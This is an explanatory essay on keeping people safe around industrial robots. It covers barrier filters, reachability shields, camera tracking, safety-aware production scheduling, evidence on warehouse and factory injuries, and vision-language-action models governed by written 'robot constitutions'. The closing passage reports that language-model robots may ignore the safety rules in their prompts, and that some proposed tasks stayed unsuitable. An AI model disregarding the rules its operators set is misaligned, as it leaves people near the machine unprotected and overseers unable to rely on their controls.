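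A filter can protect things other than people. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used one on a Unitree G1 that an operator steered through a virtual-reality headset. The filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the switch next to the target. The robot operated the target switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never triggered the neighbouring one. In simulation, all nine attempts with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it. The robot uses its camera to model the scene only once, before the arm starts to move, so the filter cannot account for a technician who steps up to the panel afterwards.

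Other controllers use virtual springs to push the arm away from people, which makes a close approach less likely but doesn't limit how close the arm can get. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), the time the robot spent inside the protective separation distance depended on how the researchers tuned the springs. They also assumed that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, half the usual figure.

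### Three controllers on the same arm

In June 2026, Parma and colleagues published an experiment that compares a filter with the standard way of controlling distance. To account for the braking distance, their software predicts how close the arm and the person will come while the arm reacts for 0.15 s and then brakes. They define h as that closest distance minus 0.25 m.

The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration as well as their speed. Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 m/s is 1.0 m from somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the person keeps the same speed, the gap will be about 32 cm when the arm has stopped, so h is 7 cm. If the person is slowing down at 2 m/s², the gap will be about 44 cm and h rises to 19 cm, which lets the arm move faster. But the person could speed up again. The researchers rely on the 0.25 m allowance to cover such errors, and they update the prediction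 500 times a second.

They compared three controllers on a UR10e arm:

- The baseline keeps the arm exactly on its path and scales its speed according to the standard formula.
- The free filter lets the arm leave its path as far as necessary.
- The tube controller lets it leave the path only within a set margin for each joint, and can also slow it down.

Each controller ran a pick-and-place job in simulation for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, against the same recorded human movements.

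| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of the planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Free filter | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Tube controller | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

Not all of the free filter's 994 laps would be useful in a pick-and-place task, where the arm must reach both the part and the place where it belongs. If the arm missed waypoints at random, it would reach both in only about 40% of laps, or roughly 390. By the same calculation, the tube controller would complete about 680 useful laps, which is still a great improvement on 41. But a gearbox needs eight screws, and an arm with a 92.91% chance of reaching each hole would reach all eight in only 56% of gearboxes. The task program would therefore have to check each screw and go back for the ones the arm missed.

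The tube controller also stayed closer to the path than the free filter. Its average error was 14 mm rather than 38 mm in simulation, and 11 mm rather than 23 mm on the physical robot. The paper gives the basic width of the tube as 4.43 radians, or 254 degrees, which would hardly restrict a joint at all. This is probably a misprint, perhaps for 4.43 degrees, but anyone copying the settings would need to check.

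The baseline completed only 41 laps. The tube controller completed 789 at 81% of the planned speed, so an arm averaging 15% should have managed about 146. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The baseline also assumes a constant walking speed and can't leave its path, while the other two controllers use measured acceleration and can leave theirs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from less cautious prediction and how much from the ability to dodge. Both would help far less in a cell where people rarely approached the arm.

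### A guarantee that the plots contradict

The researchers' plots show that h repeatedly fell below zero, breaching the limit, during a test on the physical robot with live tracking, although they conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety". The arm was already backing away in some of these intervals, but it was still moving towards the person in others, which the researchers mark in red and call potentially hazardous.

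The researchers explain that the person's movement changed faster than the software had estimated and that the arm can't reverse instantly. In the red intervals the arm was usually braking, and it often began to retreat soon afterwards. A negative h means only that the predicted gap was less than 25 cm, not that the arm hit anyone. They suggest a larger allowance, which would make red intervals rarer but would reduce the filter's speed gain.

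The theorem is sound, but it applies only if a permitted command always exists. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) criticises papers on control barrier functions for assuming this instead of checking it against the machine's true limits. According to the paper, without that check the guarantee means only that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

The one-dimensional example fails the same check. Suppose the arm is at rest and a person 0.5 m away suddenly walks toward it at 1.6 m/s. h is then 0.25 m, so the situation counts as safe, yet the condition requires the arm to retreat at 1.1 m/s immediately. An arm that accelerates at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.44 s to reach that speed, and by then the person is 4 cm away. No formula can make a robot keep a fixed distance from someone who can change speed faster than it can. A designer can promise only that the arm will be at rest,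 or moving slowly enough to be harmless, when it touches the person.

### What happens when the calculation is late

At 500 checks a second, the computer has 2 ms to work out each command. In Parma and colleagues' tests, it missed this deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, since each hour has 1.8 million cycles. Each time, the arm carried on with the command from the previous cycle.

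A single miss changes very little. In 2 ms a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3 mm and an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 2 mm, and the allowance for errors is 250 mm. Counting every miss as a dangerous failure would therefore overstate the risk, making the system appear about seven million times worse than PL d allows. A miss becomes dangerous only if someone is close by, the old command is wrong for the new situation and the delay lasts. If the computer froze for 100 ms, the arm and the person would come 26 cm closer together, which is more than the allowance. The paper reports the total number of misses but not whether they came singly or in runs, which matters more. A watchdog that stops the arm after a few misses in a row would deal with most of this hazard.

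If the calculation finishes on time but finds that no permitted command exists, the controller instead brakes as hard as the motors allow and halts progress along the path. Liu and colleagues' filter holds the arm's current position in that case. Either response is reasonable for a fixed arm, because it can stand still.

### Moving only when a checked stop is ready

Another family of methods avoids the problem of the missing command with the same idea as the black-box version of Simplex. The arm makes each short movement only if the software has checked it together with a complete stop that could follow. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check.

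*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how SARA shield, the version from researchers at the Technical University of Munich, checks for contact. The software uses reachability analysis to calculate every point that each part of the arm could occupy until the arm has stopped. It does the same for each part of the person's body, assuming that it could move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. If the two regions don't overlap, contact is impossible as long as the assumptions hold.

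Suppose an arm is moving at 0.5 m/s towards a hand 0.5 m away. The position data are 50 ms old and may be wrong by 2 cm. The next movement lasts 6 ms, and stopping the arm takes another 0.2 s. These times add up to 0.256 s, in which a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could travel 41 cm and the arm about 5 cm. With the 2 cm error, they could close 48 cm of the 50 cm gap, so the movement passes the check. A later SARA study assumes that people can move at 2.0 m/s, which adds another 10 cm, so the same movement would fail.

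SARA shield also permits some contact. If the regions overlap, it checks whether the arm could trap the body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. The arm can trap a body part only if the gap is narrower than that part and the arm is moving towards the surface. The software then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. For a tool with a sharp edge, the limit for a hand is 0.02 J if the arm could trap it and 0.375 J if the hand is free to move away. With an effective mass of 11 kg, the gearbox arm could move at 6 cm/s in the first case and 26 cm/s in the second.

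### How much production each method costs

To compare methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, including driving screws and stacking blocks, for three minutes each. The robot, a Schunk arm, stood still during the recordings. The researchers then simulated how much of a pick-and-place job the robot would have completed under each method, compared with running at full speed and ignoring the person. The results below are for a blunt tool.

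| Method | Share of the job completed | Average computing time per check | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | No |
| Checked stop, no contact allowed | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 0.22 ms | No |
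| Speed limit based on the arm's effective mass | 83.4% | 1.00 ms | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms | Yes |

If the gearbox arm could otherwise finish 240 gearboxes in a shift, and the worker stayed as close as these participants did, SARA shield would reduce the output to about 222. Checked stops with no contact would reduce it to 142, and a simple stopping zone would reduce it to 16. The large loss with a stopping zone is why factories tolerate floor scanners only where people seldom come close.

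The participants might have behaved differently beside a moving arm, so the researchers repeated the tasks on the physical robot. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the job, while the method with checked stops and no contact completed 55.9%. These results were much the same as in simulation.

For a blunt tool, distinguishing cases where trapping is possible from cases where it isn't raised the completed share from 82.3% to 92.6%, almost exactly as much as for sharp tools. This is puzzling because SARA's energy limits for a blunt tool are the same in both cases, so the distinction shouldn't help.

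The researchers also tested four tool shapes by driving the arm into a force-measuring device, using the limits for five parts of the body. No measured force exceeded its limit. The researchers had entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests support the energy calculation but don't show whether the system can find a person.

The percentages don't show whether SARA shield is better than Parma and colleagues' tube controller, because nobody has yet run both systems on the same arm with the same people. Slowing down along a fixed path left the arm at 15% of its planned speed in one study, while a similar method completed 56 to 59% of the job in the other. The difference probably has more to do with how close people stood than with the software.

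Some factories may not need to run the check continuously. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), engineers applied SARA's energy calculation to a deployed robot's movements. The peak energy was 0.295 J, below the limit of 0.49 J for a hand. Calculating the energy in advance takes much less computation than checking it continuously, but it covers only the movements the engineers analysed.

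### Finding people with cameras

In the 2024 experiments, SARA shield located people with a motion-tracking system. Few factory workers would accept such a system if they had to wear markers all day. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with cameras and a neural network that predicts where 13 points on the body will be over the next 0.4 s.

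Around each predicted point, the software draws a sphere meant to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The researchers set its size by conformal prediction. They ran the network on recordings with known true positions, measured its errors and chose a radius large enough to cover 99.99% of them. The typical region was 7.6 times smaller than one that assumes a person can move at 2.0 m/s in any direction, which leaves the arm more room to work. On new recordings, the true position fell outside the sphere about once in 6,000 predictions, somewhat more often than the intended once in 10,000.

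A failed prediction is dangerous only if the arm then hits the person. The researchers placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times, and four of these placements led to dangerous contact. From this they calculated that the dangerous failure rate is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for PL d.

This result depends heavily on the test. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, a worker who stood there all hour would face about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL a. The test movements came from a single person, and the researchers had removed any faster than 2.0 m/s. They say the result is necessary but not sufficient for PL d, because the system has no redundant channel.

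A stricter radius, chosen to cover all the points of a prediction at once, still gave a typical region 40% smaller than under the 2.0 m/s assumption. The calculated failure rate was about 50 times lower than with the smaller spheres. For a bench where someone stands all day, the stricter radius looks like the better choice, even though the largest regions were bigger and would stop the arm more often.

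The cameras also add computing time. SARA's own check takes about 0.4 ms, but finding the person and predicting their movement takes a median of 66 ms on a powerful desktop computer. Checking whether the camera image resembles the training data takes more than half of that time.

### How a filter fails, and how to notice

Barrier filters and reachability shields both depend on detecting the person. A hand behind a gearbox housing produces no position data, so the filter may not limit the arm, which then speeds up when it should slow down. Engineers can look for this in the logs as a drop in the number of tracked body points while the arm's speed rises. A safer design treats any space the sensors can't see as occupied, or keeps expanding the region where the hand could be, starting from its last known position. A hand last seen 1 m from the arm could reach it in about 0.6 s, so the arm would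 have to be at rest by then.

The 2026 camera system fills short gaps with its own earlier predictions and accepts a new prediction only after three good images in a row. It assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, and the researchers plan to handle people entering or leaving in later work. In the simulated failure test, the system's check for unfamiliar input removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, so the check adds little protection against ordinary errors.

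Late sensor data are harder to notice. A person moving at 1.6 m/s travels 11 cm during a 66 ms delay, so the software has their position wrong by that distance. In the earlier example of the arm and the hand, the movement would fail the check if the software allowed for a 66 ms delay, but it passes if the software is still set for 50 ms. The filter's log also looks normal, because it records the same late positions that the filter used. As with a slow scanner, somebody can find the fault only by using a separate sensor to time the arm's response to a test object.

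A wrong model of the robot often follows a repair or a change of tool. If a heavier screwdriver reduces the arm's braking from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s², stopping from 1 m/s takes 25 cm instead of 20. Signs of a wrong model are that h dips below zero by a similar amount at the end of every hard stop, or that measured acceleration consistently falls short of the command. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) found that the guarantee still holds when the model is wrong, but for a somewhat larger region than intended. In one dimension, if the gap closes 0.2 m/s faster than the model predicts, a filter with a gain of 2 per second may let the gap shrink by another 10 cm, from 25 cm to 15 cm. A higher gain reduces this error but requires harder braking. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), some reachability methods instead allow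 for a range of possible masses and other properties from the start.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose the arm is between two people, each 0.5 m away. One walks in at 1.6 m/s, so the arm must retreat at 1.1 m/s, but the limit protecting the person standing behind it allows a retreat of only 0.5 m/s. No command satisfies both conditions. Operators would see the arm stop abruptly or jerk back and forth, and the log would record that the calculation found no solution. Programmers can loosen the limits on path and speed, but they should not loosen those that protect people, even if that would clear the error.

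The arm can get stuck even when the filter works correctly. If a person stands directly between the arm and its target, the nearest permitted command eventually becomes zero, even though a longer route is free. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. A stuck arm harms nobody directly, but a worker who keeps finding it frozen may reach in to free it.

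### Running a filter above the safety controller

A factory can put the filter in the production software and leave the safety controller beneath it unchanged. The safety controller still stops the arm if the filter makes a mistake, so the filter needs no performance level.

Tonola and colleagues use a similar arrangement to avoid unnecessary stops. Their software changes the arm's path at least five times a second, while a separate safety module enforces the speed limits. To choose a path, the software multiplies the normal time for each stretch by the predicted slowdown near people. If the arm must move at a quarter of full speed because a worker is close, a direct route that normally takes 2 s takes 8 s, so a 3 s detour is faster. The researchers report efficiency gains of up to 60% over standard methods.

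This arrangement limits how much the factory can gain. If the safety controller applies the standard distance formula, it will still slow or stop the arm in many situations where Parma and colleagues' tube controller kept it moving. To get close to 789 laps instead of 41, the factory would have to rely on the filter, its cameras and its computer for protection. Parma and colleagues ran their calculation in Python on a desktop processor, which is not built for safety functions. *Online Active Safety for Robotic Manipulators* combines the two approaches, using a filter to keep the arm out of the region people could reach, but it still depends on reliable tracking.

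A walking robot can't use a reachability shield in the same way, because the shield requires every movement to end in a stop that works, and the robot's balancing software can't yet guarantee one.

In the gearbox cell, the arm could take detours between the rack and the bench, where a few centimetres make no difference. At the bench it needs to follow its path exactly, so the filter should slow it there without diverting it, and the wide sleeve on the screwdriver and the barrier around the descending housing should stay in place.

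## Production planning and the pace of work

The production planner's schedule in the gearbox cell can injure people even though the planner never moves the arm. An order for 240 gearboxes a shift requires the worker to load and unload the bench every two minutes for eight hours, which can strain a shoulder. The planner can also send people into a cell at a bad time, for example by booking a cleaner for the same 15 minutes as an urgent order. The safety controller would probably stop the arm for the cleaner, but it can't detect a strained shoulder.

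### Putting a price on exposure

Planning software usually scores each possible schedule and selects the one with the highest score. The simplest way to include safety is to subtract a penalty from the score. Suppose the factory earns 100 for each gearbox, and the software subtracts a penalty for every minute that the worker and the moving arm share the zone around the bench.

In the shared plan, each gearbox takes 2 minutes, including 30 seconds when the worker loads gears while the arm is moving. In the separated plan, the arm waits while the worker loads, so each gearbox takes 2.5 minutes. The table compares the two plans over an eight-hour shift.

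| Plan | Gearboxes | Shared minutes | Income | Score at a penalty of 30 | Score at a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 240 | 120 | 24,000 | 20,400 | 18,000 |
| Separated | 192 | 0 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 |

The separated plan earns 4,800 less than the shared plan but avoids 120 shared minutes, so the two plans score the same at a penalty of 40 per minute. The software selects the shared plan below that penalty and the separated plan above it.

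The break-even penalty changes with the commercial figures. If the price of a gearbox rises to 150, the break-even penalty rises to 60, so a penalty of 50 no longer keeps the worker and the arm apart. If the price stays the same but the customer charges the factory 10,000 for an incomplete order, the break-even penalty is about 123. This can happen without anyone changing the safety setting, and a sales manager who agrees to a late-delivery charge may not know that it affects who stands next to a moving robot.

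Setting the penalty very high only postpones the problem until somebody enters an even larger number elsewhere. The penalty is also the same for every shared minute, whether the arm is moving slowly or at full speed, unless the programmer weights them differently.

### Hard constraints and orders that don't fit

A hard constraint excludes unsafe plans before the software compares scores. If the constraint forbids shared minutes, the software rejects any plan that includes them, however well it scores. Engineers who train learned policies must also choose between a penalty and a constraint.

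A constraint can also be a cap on shared time. If the risk assessment allows 30 shared minutes per shift, the factory can make 60 gearboxes with sharing and 144 without. The total of 204 is 12 more than with no sharing, so at 100 per gearbox, each permitted minute is worth 40. Economists call this the constraint's shadow price, and it helps in deciding what to buy. A turntable would let the worker load one side while the arm works behind a screen on the other. If it restored the full 240 gearboxes without any sharing and cost 48,000, it would pay for itself in ten shifts.

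The drawback of a hard constraint is that it may be impossible to satisfy. The order is for 240 gearboxes by the end of the shift, but the cell can make only 192 with no shared minutes. Software that treats both requirements as absolute will report no solution and produce no schedule. The shift leader then has to improvise one, quite possibly with more sharing than any plan the software considered.

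A better design keeps the exposure limit as a hard constraint and lets the quantity and due date change. The software would then schedule 192 gearboxes for this shift and show that the other 48 need two more hours. A manager can deliver them late, pay for overtime or move them to another cell. The software should not loosen the exposure limit by itself, even slightly, because that would turn the constraint back into a penalty.

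The production manager can reasonably control quantities, dates and overtime. The exposure limit comes from the risk assessment, so only the person responsible for that assessment should be able to change it, after reassessing the hazard and preferably not under deadline pressure. The software should record who changed the limit and why, and restore the old value when a temporary change expires. None of these changes should alter the safety controller's settings, which the planner should not have permission to change.

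Penalties are still useful for choosing among schedules that meet every limit. For example, a small penalty on heavy lifts at the end of the shift can make the software choose the schedule with fewer of them.

### Requirements that fit in a schedule

The no-sharing rule gives the worker and the arm separate time windows. Starting the arm's window by the clock is dangerous, because people don't work to the second. If loading takes 30 seconds on average and the worker's window lasts exactly 30 seconds, the worker will still be at the bench when it closes in roughly half the cycles. The arm should therefore start only when the sensors show that the bench is clear, and the planner should delay the later jobs to match. The planner runs on an ordinary computer and has data only on where people are supposed to be, so the scanner and the gate lock remain necessary. Comparing the plan with the scanner's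 log can expose a bad schedule. If the plan contains no shared minutes but the log contains 25 a shift, people are doing a job that the plan leaves out.

Production plans often leave no time for clearing jams. Suppose a cell jams five times a shift, and clearing each jam takes four minutes with the arm properly stopped but only one minute if the worker reaches in while it is live. A plan for 240 gearboxes uses all 480 minutes of the shift, so a worker who follows the procedure falls 20 minutes behind. A plan for 230 gearboxes leaves the 20 minutes needed. Making ten fewer gearboxes seems a small loss, given how many robot accidents happen during brief interruptions.

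Maintenance needs a slot that the planner can't postpone to increase output. The weekly service takes an hour, in which the cell could make 30 gearboxes worth 3,000, so a planner that counts only income will postpone the service every week. A constraint could block orders to the cell once it has run for 40 hours since its last service. The slot should end when the technician signs off the work, even if that is after the booked hour.

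The schedule can also cap repetition and load. Suppose the worker lifts a 4 kg gear set onto the bench and a 7 kg finished gearbox off it. Over 240 gearboxes, that adds up to 2,640 kg. If an ergonomist set a limit of 2,000 kg per person per shift, one worker could handle 181 gearboxes. Two workers who swapped jobs halfway through the shift would lift 1,320 kg each, and the factory would lose no output, provided the other job didn't strain the same muscles. The cap has to apply to each person's total across all cells, or the planner could move somebody who has reached the limit in one cell to heavy work in another. The schedule also needs an hourly cap, because after a two-hour breakdown, a planner with only a shift limit could schedule all 240 gearboxes in the remaining six hours, or one every 90 seconds.

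*Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) cites several existing methods that divide tasks between people and robots according to ergonomics, and a safety-aware scheduling architecture. Amazon uses something similar every day. Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023), in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, describe how the company redesigned its picking algorithm so that people and robots could work together effectively. According to Amazon, its software also directs workers to pick and stow products between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. Amazon doesn't report the effect on output. If those reductions are per item, handling 6% more items would cancel the benefit to the back.

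### Injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses

The most direct evidence on pace comes from warehouses, where robots took over much of the walking and lifting but left people to pick items by hand. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using yearly records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. Injuries counted as severe only if the person missed work. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

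Whether injuries rise overall depends on the original mix of severe and non-severe injuries. A warehouse with 100 of each would go from 200 injuries to 237. One with 200 severe and 100 non-severe would go from 300 to 297.

The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to faster work. At the robotic sites, sprains and strains rose relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures during the busiest periods, such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. The team also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that people at robotic sites called the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and that some described picking targets two to three times as high as at other sites. The posts are weak evidence of typical targets because the people who write them may not be representative.

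Amazon decided which warehouses received robots, so the two groups may also differ in their buildings, goods and staff. The definition of "severe" is also weak, because if a manager finds light work for somebody with a bad back, that person misses no days and the injury counts as non-severe. In the warehouse with 200 severe and 100 non-severe injuries, relabelling 40% of the severe ones would raise the non-severe count to 180, about what the study found. With 100 of each, relabelling would account for only 40 of the 77 extra non-severe injuries. Relabelling can't explain why strains rose relative to cuts in busy weeks, so the evidence for an effect of pace still seems fairly good.

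Union researchers reached a different result for serious injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition that works with unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, according to a report quoted by OnLabor. That was more than 54% above the rate at Amazon's other sites. Both findings could be correct if the coalition's "serious" injuries include those that put people on light duty, which the academic study would count as non-severe.

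### Amazon's answer on pace

Amazon says that recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) and lost-time injuries were both less frequent at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2022. Amazon gives no figures and doesn't adjust for differences between the sites. Its statement also covers a later year than the academic study, so conditions may have improved in between.

Amazon made its fullest case on pace in a reply to a US Senate committee that had accused it of accepting injuries in exchange for speed. It argued that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its lost-time rate fell by 75%. But Amazon explains in the same reply that faster delivery comes from storing products closer to customers. Delivery speed is therefore a poor measure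 of how fast people pick, and the comparison is weak evidence on whether faster picking causes strains.

Amazon's legal argument is stronger. By the company's account, a judge in Washington state heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and the ruling survived an appeal. Amazon also reports that the federal regulator, OSHA, agreed in a settlement to withdraw all but one of its ergonomic citations. The ruling is a reason not to treat the question as settled, though it doesn't establish that the pace is safe.

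There is less agreement on what Amazon learned from its own research. An internal project called Soteria examined whether the company's system for giving workers performance feedback was linked to injuries. Amazon says that its economists found the project flawed and that the company never used it. The Senate HELP Committee says that Soteria proposed ways to reduce injuries and that there is no evidence Amazon adopted them. A second project tested forced breaks, which Amazon says were ineffective. A journalist interviewed by Marketplace (2020) said that OSHA had recommended an extra break and job rotation soon after the robots arrived, and that Amazon tried some rotation but did not introduce it across its network.

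Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% over the six years to 2025. Its rate of strains and similar disorders fell by the same percentage, though these still make up more than half of recordable injuries. The lost-time rate fell by 70%, so the share of injured people who missed work roughly halved. That could be because injuries became milder or because more injured people were given light-duty jobs. Amazon had promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, but the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) finds that the 2024 rate was more than 80% above that goal.

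Amazon says it bases its targets on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and regards this as proof that the targets are reasonable. This method could push the pace upwards, because if the slowest workers speed up to meet the target, the team's results improve and the next target may be higher. It also doesn't measure strain. People can keep up a pace for a week that would injure them over a year, so planning software needs an upper limit that isn't based on the previous week's output.

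### Factories show a different pattern

Studies of factories are more favourable to robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) is the US study that linked robots to fewer injuries per worker. The researchers used injury records from about 80,000 US workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. They had no data on which workplaces owned robots, so they estimated each region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. To separate the effect of robots from local events, such as a factory losing orders, they used only the part of the increase in exposure that they could predict from robot adoption in the same industries in Europe.

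The table shows the estimated effect of 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers on three overlapping measures.

| Injuries a year per 100 full-time workers | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.1 | −1.2 |
| Injuries leading to days off, restricted work or a job transfer | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.2 | No significant change |

This is almost the reverse of the Amazon result, with fewer of the less serious injuries and no clear change in those that kept people off work. A plausible reason is that a welding or painting robot takes over a whole strenuous task, while a warehouse robot takes over the walking and leaves the picker with more of the same arm movements. The reduction came from manufacturing, and the researchers found no significant effect in transport or retail. The gearbox cell is in a factory, but like the warehouse robot, its arm takes over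 only part of the job. It drives the screws, and the worker repeats the lifting at the arm's pace.

The results don't transfer easily to other factories. The injury records came mostly from larger workplaces in hazardous industries, and the data series ended in 2011. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, use the same general method and point out that car manufacturing took 81% of new US industrial robots between 2004 and 2016. Because of this concentration, their data on 19 industries amount to about two independent cases. They find that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications for disability benefits by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. Applications also depend on whether people can find or keep a job, so this is only indirect evidence about injuries. The paper also cites studies finding that robots reduced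 workplace accidents in Italy and compensation claims in South Korea.

A European study covered 15 manufacturing industries in 18 countries from 2011 to 2019, according to ITIF (2025), a US think tank. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, written by one of the researchers for the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, summarises the results. Growth in robots was associated with a 3.2% fall in injury rates and a 4.3% fall in death rates. The benefit appeared in high-tech industries such as electronics, but not in the low-tech ones where most injuries happen. It also appeared only where works councils, which represent employees, share in decisions instead of merely being consulted. Countries with strong works councils differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the councils made the robots safer. The finding is still a reason to let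 workers at the bench help set the caps on repetition and load.

*Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) matched Norwegian firms' robot imports to their employees' sick leave. Average sick leave lasted about 1.7 days longer after the robots arrived, and about five days longer for manual workers with routine tasks, mainly because of muscle and joint problems. Injuries rose only among technical staff, especially maintenance engineers. This pattern is what one would expect if robots sped up the remaining manual work and exposed technicians to new machinery, but firms may also have reorganised in other ways when they bought robots.

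A factory that counts only lost days could miss much of this harm. It should also record first-aid visits, moves to light duty and reports of pain, and compare them with the number of units each person handled that week. If strains rise whenever the planner schedules more than 200 gearboxes a shift, the factory has evidence for a lower cap, even if the robot arm has never exceeded a limit.

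## Robots run by learned models and plain-language instructions

In the gearbox cell, a programmer can slow the arm near the bench by finding that step in the task program and changing its speed. Some newer robots have no task program. An operator says "put the housing on the bench", and a neural network turns the sentence and the camera image into movements. Engineers call this kind of network a vision-language-action model (VLA). It is a type of learned policy, or controller trained from data.

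### From a sentence to a movement

The model cuts the camera image into small patches and the instruction into fragments of words, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. A large network combines these lists, and a decoder turns the result into a movement. In a simple design, seven numbers describe the movement: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how far it turns and one for how far it opens. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and repeats the calculation, often several times a second.

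Developers train such a model in stages, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains. They start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations, many of them made by people steering the robot remotely. For each recorded image, training moves the network's output closer to the recorded action. Some developers add a stage that rewards the results people prefer.

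Training a robot on demonstrations doesn't produce any code that deals specifically with people's hands. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the robot is folding a towel or driving a screw. The robot's behaviour depends on the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones keep it away from people. If the demonstrators always waited for a clear bench, the network may have learned to wait, or it may have learned nothing about hands because none appeared in the pictures.

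Google DeepMind has one of the best-documented families of these models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a VLA that could control robots directly, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor in July 2026. In the new version, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a VLA turns each step into motor commands for a two-armed robot or a whole humanoid. A smaller VLA, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), runs on the robot itself. Developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Adapting the model changes its weights, so safety tests of the original no longer cover the adapted version.

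These models still fail often. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's review, reproduces DeepMind's published success rates, including 89.6% for precise insertion with a gripper and 36% for screwing in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand. If the gearbox arm placed 89.6% of its screws correctly, it would miss about 200 of the 1,920 screws in a 240-gearbox shift. Each miss could lead a worker to reach into the machine.

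### Harm by force and harm by meaning

The earlier limits on distance, speed and force deal with physical safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the common-sense constraints that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

Suppose a robot tidying the gearbox cell puts a can of solvent on a shelf beside a heater. It moves at 0.1 m/s, nobody is within two metres and the gripper doesn't dent the can. The robot stays within every limit in the safety controller, but an hour later the vapour catches fire. The controller has no data on what is in the can, but a model that reads the label correctly may have only a rough estimate of how far the gripper is from somebody's hand.

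Designers can guard against some of these hazards by restricting where the arm can go. For example, they could forbid it to enter the space around the heater while holding anything. This rule requires no understanding of solvents, but it would also block harmless loads such as a box of bolts, much as the floor scanner stops the arm for a trolley. Such rules also cover only hazards that somebody has thought of, and people give robots plain-language instructions so that they don't have to plan every task.

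Designers can't add a rule to the network as a line of code. Instead, they can write rules into the text the model receives, train the weights to avoid harm, have a second model review the plan, or check movement commands before they reach the motors.

### Written rules and the robot constitution

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues cite the remark to show what has changed, now that a developer can paste rules in English into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the instruction.

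Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) called their list of such rules a "robot constitution" in *AutoRT*. AutoRT was a Google DeepMind system that sent robots around four office buildings for seven months to collect training data. One model described what the robot's camera showed, and a language model proposed tasks. The constitution began with rules adapted from Asimov's laws. Its safety rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and its "embodiment" rules covered the robot's limits, such as having only one arm. The operator could add guidance.

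To test the constitution, the researchers set up five difficult scenes containing people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, 9 of the 50 tasks that the model proposed were safe and feasible. Adding the page-long constitution to the prompt raised the number to 35, but the other 15 were still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not follow the instructions in its prompt.

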